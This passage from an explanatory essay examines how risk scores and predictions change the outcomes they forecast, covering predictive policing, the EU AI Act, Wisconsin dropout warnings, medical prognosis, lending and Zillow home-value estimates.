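| Police then record more offences for the same amount of crime | Suggested by shooting arrests in Chicago; not found in Los Angeles |
| Those records feed later forecasts | Built into Chicago's later models, but interrupted for over two years; arrests did not feed the Los Angeles model |
| Forecasts move further and further from actual crime | Simulated with Oakland's records and proved for the urn |

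The last step is the hardest to observe in a real city, because it requires a measure of crime that does not depend on the police. For burglary, researchers could repeat a victim survey in the same neighbourhoods before and after a department adopts the software. Drug possession has no victim to survey, so they would need local surveys of drug use. Both kinds of survey would be much more informative if the department introduced the software in randomly chosen districts and kept it out of the others for months, instead of switching maps every day.

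### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that help an official assess someone's involvement in a crime from verifiable facts already linked to it. It has applied since 2 February 2025, when the Act's original prohibitions took effect (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

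The Act also regulates feedback loops in "high-risk" systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. High-risk systems include police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and those that assess a person's risk of offending without relying solely on profiling.

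This rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. That regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include these police tools, now start on 2 December 2027.

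Chicago's first list would probably have counted as high-risk, because it forecast who would be killed. The ban might have covered the later versions, depending on whether police relied on anything besides profiling. Maps like those in Los Angeles forecast where crime will happen and do not assess individuals, so they generally fall outside the ban. The Act's list of high-risk police uses does not expressly mention them either, so the rule on feedback loops may not apply to the kind of system that Lum and Isaac simulated.

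## Do risk scores change the outcomes they predict?

Graduations, deaths, loan defaults and house sales leave more reliable records than drug offences do. If more pupils graduate after a school adopts a risk score, the increase doesn't come from officials looking harder for graduates, but something other than the score may have caused it. The table shows who acts on each of four kinds of score and what should happen if the score works.

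| Score | Who acts on it | What should happen if it works |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil's chance of graduating | School counsellors | Pupils with low scores graduate more often than predicted |
| A patient's chance of surviving | Doctors and families | Treatment goes to the patients who gain most from it |
| A borrower's chance of defaulting | The lender | The lender avoids bad loans without causing defaults |
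| A home's likely sale price | Sellers and buyers | Both sides bargain with a better idea of what the home is worth |

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

About half of American public schools had an early warning system for dropouts by 2015. Wisconsin's system, launched in 2012, estimates the chance that each pupil in grades five to eight (mostly aged 10 to 14) will finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 facts, such as test scores, race, family income and school size. Twice a year, schools receive a list that marks each pupil green for low risk, yellow for moderate or red for high, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

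Counsellors mainly use the colours to decide which new high-school pupils to look at first. The state recommends but does not require immediate action, such as tutoring or counselling, for pupils marked red.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues argue in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023) that a high-risk label should be a self-negating prophecy, because it is meant to get pupils the help they need to graduate.

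The researchers followed about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of those marked green graduated on time, as did 83% of those marked yellow and just under 70% of those marked red. Wisconsin's scores had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.80, which means there was an 80% chance that a randomly chosen pupil who graduated on time had a higher score than a randomly chosen pupil who did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that perfectly separated the two groups would give 1.

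Pupils graduated more often than their scores predicted. White pupils with a score of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time, and so did non-white pupils with a score of about 60%. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore help white pupils before non-white pupils who were just as likely to drop out.

A successful warning would make a prediction look too pessimistic, but the gap of 45 percentage points is far larger than any effect the researchers found, so the warnings alone are unlikely to explain it.

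To estimate that effect, they compared pupils just above and below the state's cut-offs. For most pupils, a score below about 75.5% meant a red label. Among 1,888 pupils within one point of that line, a red label instead of a yellow one raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). A yellow label instead of a green one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

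The labels may have had no effect. If the 4.8-point difference is real, it is a large benefit, about equal to the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the comparison included too few pupils to tell, because an effect smaller than about seven points would have been hard to distinguish from chance. It also compared red labels with yellow ones rather than with having no system, so if counsellors helped pupils with either label, it would miss part of the warnings' effect.

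Randomised trials of other warning systems have not shown a large benefit. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 Midwestern schools with about 38,000 pupils. After a year, the schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. Both trials were short, so they provide little evidence about graduation.

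A warning system that helps pupils graduate might look almost as accurate as one that has no effect. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade and marks 11% of them red, or roughly 7,150. If the label raised their chance of graduating from 65% to 70%, about 360 more pupils would graduate each year. But pupils marked red would still graduate far less often than those marked green, so the AUC would hardly change.

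### Does a more accurate score help more pupils?

Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether Wisconsin needs individual scores. They trained one model on everything the state knows about a pupil and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district. Among the 11% of pupils each model rated most likely to drop out, 61% graduated in the full model's group and 68% in the school-based model's group.

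The full model was therefore better at finding future dropouts, but this may not lead to more graduates. Suppose the available help raises any student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, unless she was almost certain to graduate anyway. The help would then produce the same number of extra graduates in either group.

This argument depends on the help working equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. The school-based model picked pupils with better attendance and test scores, so the researchers think these pupils might respond better to the help. A school-based system would also overlook struggling pupils in good schools, though the researchers expect counsellors there to have more time for them.

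Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that predictions for whole schools or districts would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". Such predictions could guide spending on smaller classes or better buildings, which a counsellor with a list of names cannot provide. The researchers warn that the result may not hold where poverty is less segregated.

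### A harmful rule that looks like a success

Schools are meant to give the most help to students with the worst predicted outcomes. Doctors sometimes give the least treatment to patients with the worst predicted outcomes, because these patients seem unlikely to benefit and the treatment is scarce or has severe side effects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can harm patients while the model appears to work well.

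In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer. Because of the side effects, it decides to treat only the patients with the best chance of surviving six months. Its model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most from it.

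The figures below are invented, because the researchers give none. The hospital has 100 patients of each kind, and under the new rule it treats only those with a predicted survival chance above 50%.

| | Prediction | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

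Twenty more patients die, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The model already ranked patients with fast-growing tumours below the others, and the loss of treatment widens the gap in survival between the two groups. Anyone who monitors only how well the model separates survivors from non-survivors will conclude that it has improved.

In the researchers' simulations, this did not require extreme treatment effects. In some cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. The researchers have not shown that this happened in a particular hospital, but they point out that doctors use real scores in this way. One example is the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook.

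In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would reveal that something had changed, because the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive and only 20% do. More generally, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is perfectly calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then it either changed no one's treatment or changed it only for patients to whom the treatment made no difference, so it was useless for deciding whom to treat.

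This check can miss the harm in two cases. In the first, the hospital retrains the model on recent patients. The new model predicts 20% for fast-growing tumours, which is now correct, and gives doctors even more reason to withhold radiotherapy. In the second, doctors were withholding treatment from the same patients long before the model was built. A model trained on those patients' records will be calibrated from the start and remain so, because doctors who follow it continue the same harmful practice.

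### Withdrawing life support

Many patients stay unconscious after doctors restart their hearts, because their brains went without oxygen. Doctors test their reflexes and brain activity over the next few days to judge whether they will recover. If the outlook is poor, the doctors and the family may decide to withdraw life support, and the patient then dies.

Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, distinguish two kinds of self-fulfilling prophecy that can occur when doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw treatment. A transformative prophecy changes the outcome, because the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. An operative prophecy determines how the patient dies, but she would have had a poor outcome anyway. Doctors cannot tell which has occurred, because the patient dies either way. If they wrongly predict a good outcome and continue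 treatment, however, they will see their mistake.

Acting on a test's predictions also distorts research on new tests. Suppose an established test wrongly indicates a poor outcome for five patients who could recover, and doctors withdraw life support from all five. A machine-learning system that researchers are evaluating reads the same patients' brain activity and correctly indicates that they could recover. All five die, so the new system appears to have been wrong about every patient, while a system that repeated the old test's errors would appear to have been right. Hiding the new system's results from doctors does not solve this problem, because they still act on the old test.

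Researchers have asked experts to estimate what would have happened to these patients, because nobody can observe it. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 1,431 patients at one centre in Pittsburgh who had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if intensive treatment had continued.

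| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert thought so | All the experts thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of cases | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

A patient counts towards the 63.8% if only one expert saw a chance of one in a hundred. The median estimate was below 1%, though the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. These figures suggest that some deaths were transformative and that most of the patients had little chance either way, but they cannot show how many would have lived.

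A more direct approach is to study patients whose treatment continued. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients in eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days. None had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, ranging from no symptoms to moderate disability.

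In the first week, absent eye reflexes wrongly pointed to a poor outcome for five of 29 patients who later did well, and brain-wave recordings did so for two of 19 such patients. By the end of the second week, repeated testing had removed most of these errors. None of the 16 patients who then had at least two bad signs had a good outcome.

Sixteen patients is a small number. If one in ten such patients could do well, there would still be a 19% chance that none of the 16 did. But Goetze and colleagues note that studies in South Korea and Italy, where doctors rarely or never withdrew treatment, also found no false alarms when two recommended tests agreed. The German team also looked at 39 patients it had excluded because doctors withdrew life support early. These patients' test results were as bad as or worse than those of patients who did poorly despite continued treatment.

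This evidence makes it unlikely that the link between bad signs and death is entirely self-fulfilling, but it is less reassuring about early decisions. In Pittsburgh, doctors who withdrew life support because they expected severe brain damage did so a median of 76 hours after the cardiac arrest. That is within the week when single tests in the German study gave most of their wrong results.

### Interest rates and refused loans

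The bank in the earlier examples helped cause defaults by charging higher interest to borrowers it rated as risky. Suppose a woman borrows £10,000 over three years and can spare £350 a month. At an annual rate of 10%, her monthly payment is about £323, which she can afford. If the lender charges 20% because its model rates her as a bad risk, the payment is about £372 and she falls behind.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use this mechanism as their main example, but they simulated the effect rather than measuring it in real loans. A lender that raises its rate at a fixed score could measure the effect by comparing borrowers just above and below that score, as in the Wisconsin study.

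Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also prove that this kind of influence makes it hard to judge a new model from old loans. Suppose, as in the earlier bank example, that each ten-point rise in a borrower's predicted risk adds two points to her real risk. If a new model cuts the predictions for a group by 30 points and the lender lowers their rates to match, six fewer in every hundred will default than similar borrowers did before. A model fitted to the old records would be wrong by those six points. The penalty under squared error grows with the square of both the strength of the influence and the change in predictions, so doubling either quadruples it.

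Refusing loans creates the problem of selective labels, because the lender never sees whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. For example, if a lender refuses anyone with a predicted default risk above 20%, it can learn which approved applicants defaulted, but not which refused applicants would have repaid.

| | Predicted risk | True risk | Decision | What the lender learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
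| Group A | 30% | 15% | Refuse | Nothing |
| Group B | 10% | 25% | Lend | A quarter of the borrowers default |

Retraining will correct the prediction for group B, but the prediction for group A can stay wrong for as long as the lender keeps refusing that group, even though the lender is losing good customers. Doctors have the same problem after a cardiac arrest, because they can find out that a prognosis was too hopeful but not that it was too pessimistic.

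The lender can test its prediction more easily than a doctor can. It could approve 100 randomly chosen applicants from group A and see whether about 15 or about 30 default, though this might cost it some money. A doctor who continued treatment only to check a prediction might leave a patient alive in a condition that the patient and her family had wanted to avoid, and Mertens and colleagues consider this hard to justify ethically.

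### Zillow's estimates and house prices

Zillow, an American property website, publishes estimated values, called Zestimates, for about 104 million homes. Owners, neighbours and potential buyers can all look up a home's Zestimate, so the prediction can affect the home's value simply because people read it.

Estimates and sale prices both depend on the home, so to measure how estimates affect prices, researchers need cases where an estimate changed for some other reason. Yu (2020) studied 120,482 sales in the Philadelphia area and found that sale prices responded to changes in a home's estimate that were unrelated to the sale.

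In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) recorded Zillow's value estimates for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks for two years. Zillow updated its algorithm three times during 2019, and the estimates for most homes changed abruptly. Owners had no warning of the updates, which did not reflect any change in their homes.

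When an update raised a home's estimate by 1%, owners who then put it up for sale asked for 0.73% more on average. In a stricter comparison, limited to about a month before and after each update, the increase was 0.58%. Buyers also responded to the estimates, and among homes with the same asking price, a 1% higher estimate led to a 0.08% higher sale price.

For a $300,000 home, adding $3,000 to the estimate raises the asking price by about $2,200. Once the owner has set the asking price, adding another $3,000 to the estimate raises the sale price by only about $240. The $240 understates the estimate's total effect on the sale price, because a higher asking price may itself raise the sale price.

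These results depend on the assumption that sellers and buyers did not happen to change their views of the same features, such as an extra bathroom, at the same moment as Zillow did. That assumption is reasonable for sudden updates, but the smaller figure from the stricter comparison suggests that 0.73% may be a little high.

Zillow then uses asking and sale prices to revise its estimates for the home and for similar homes nearby. In 2022, it reported a median error of 6.9% for homes that were not for sale and 1.9% for those that were. The error is presumably lower partly because Zillow can see the asking price, which the owner may have based on Zillow's earlier estimate.

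Fu and colleagues found that errors in the estimates fade, although earlier theoretical work had suggested that such a loop could make the estimates self-fulfilling. The errors fade because each step passes on only part of them. Suppose Zillow overestimates one home by 10%, and its owner asks for 7.3% too much. If Zillow averages that price with accurate prices for nine other homes, a neighbour's estimate rises by only 0.73%.

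Averaging doesn't remove the error if Zillow overestimates every home in the area by 10%. But if owners always include 73% of the error in their asking prices, and Zillow uses those prices as its next estimates, the error falls to 7.3% after one round and below 1% after eight. The pandemic provided a rough test with real prices. When the United States declared a national emergency in March 2020, prices jumped in some areas and dropped in others for reasons that seemed temporary, and the differences disappeared within a few months.

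Whether an estimate should raise or lower a price is harder to say, because any extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. But both could benefit from knowing more about what a home is worth. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* describes a study that modelled the decisions of buyers and sellers of 4,027 homes in Pittsburgh. The study estimates that Zillow's figures increase sellers' profits by 4.36% and buyers' gains (the value they get beyond the price they pay) by 5.94%. Sellers are less likely to accept too little, and buyers are more likely to end up with a home that suits them.

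NYU Stern's *Zillow's Zestimate* reports the same increase in sellers' profits, but adds that an estimate that is too high can make a home take longer to sell, and one that is too low can reduce the price. It also reports that poorer neighbourhoods gain relatively more, even though the estimates there are less accurate, because people there had less information beforehand. These gains are calculated from a model of how people bargain and search, so they are less certain than the finding that estimates influence prices.

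### When a less accurate score is a success

Perdomo, who also led the Wisconsin study, describes the influence of social predictions as "a feature, not a bug". People predict disease to cure it and poverty to relieve it. If a hospital or school uses a score for this purpose, it should expect some of the score's predictions not to come true.

Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 of a clinic's untreated patients a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 1,000 a 10% risk. The clinic starts giving the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 150 heart attacks, but the model's AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups now have more similar risks. A manager who judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it and bring the heart attacks back. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this kind of success could be one reason a model performs poorly after release.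 They mention a widely used sepsis model that did badly in an outside evaluation, but do not show that this was the reason.

Accuracy also falls when a model is bad or when patients change for unrelated reasons. The table below shows how van Amsterdam and colleagues interpret a change in AUC if the model's effect on treatment is its only cause.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
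|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| High-risk patients | Everybody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Low-risk patients | Nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Low-risk patients | Everybody | Harmful | Beneficial |

The heart clinic is in the first row and the radiotherapy example in the last. The same change in accuracy can be a good or bad sign, depending on whom doctors treated before. The guide assumes that the model divides patients into only two groups and that doctors had previously treated everybody or nobody, so it doesn't apply directly to most hospitals. It also leaves out side effects, which were the hospital's reason for restricting radiotherapy.

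One response is to judge a score by the outcome it is meant to improve. Perdomo notes that developers can train a model for good outcomes instead of accurate forecasts. But a school that rewarded its model only for graduations might get a model that marked every pupil as high-risk, because every pupil would then get help. Counsellors couldn't use that label to decide whom to see first.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer models that predict what would happen both with and without treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would predict that patients with fast-growing tumours have a 40% chance of surviving with treatment and a 20% chance without it, while other patients have a 60% chance either way. The hospital could then give radiotherapy to the patients who would benefit. Their improved survival would not make the model look wrong, because its 40% forecast already assumes treatment.

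The researchers recommend testing any score in a randomised trial in which only some doctors get it, to find out whether using it improves outcomes. They add that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus on predictive performance, so a rule like the one in the radiotherapy example could pass.
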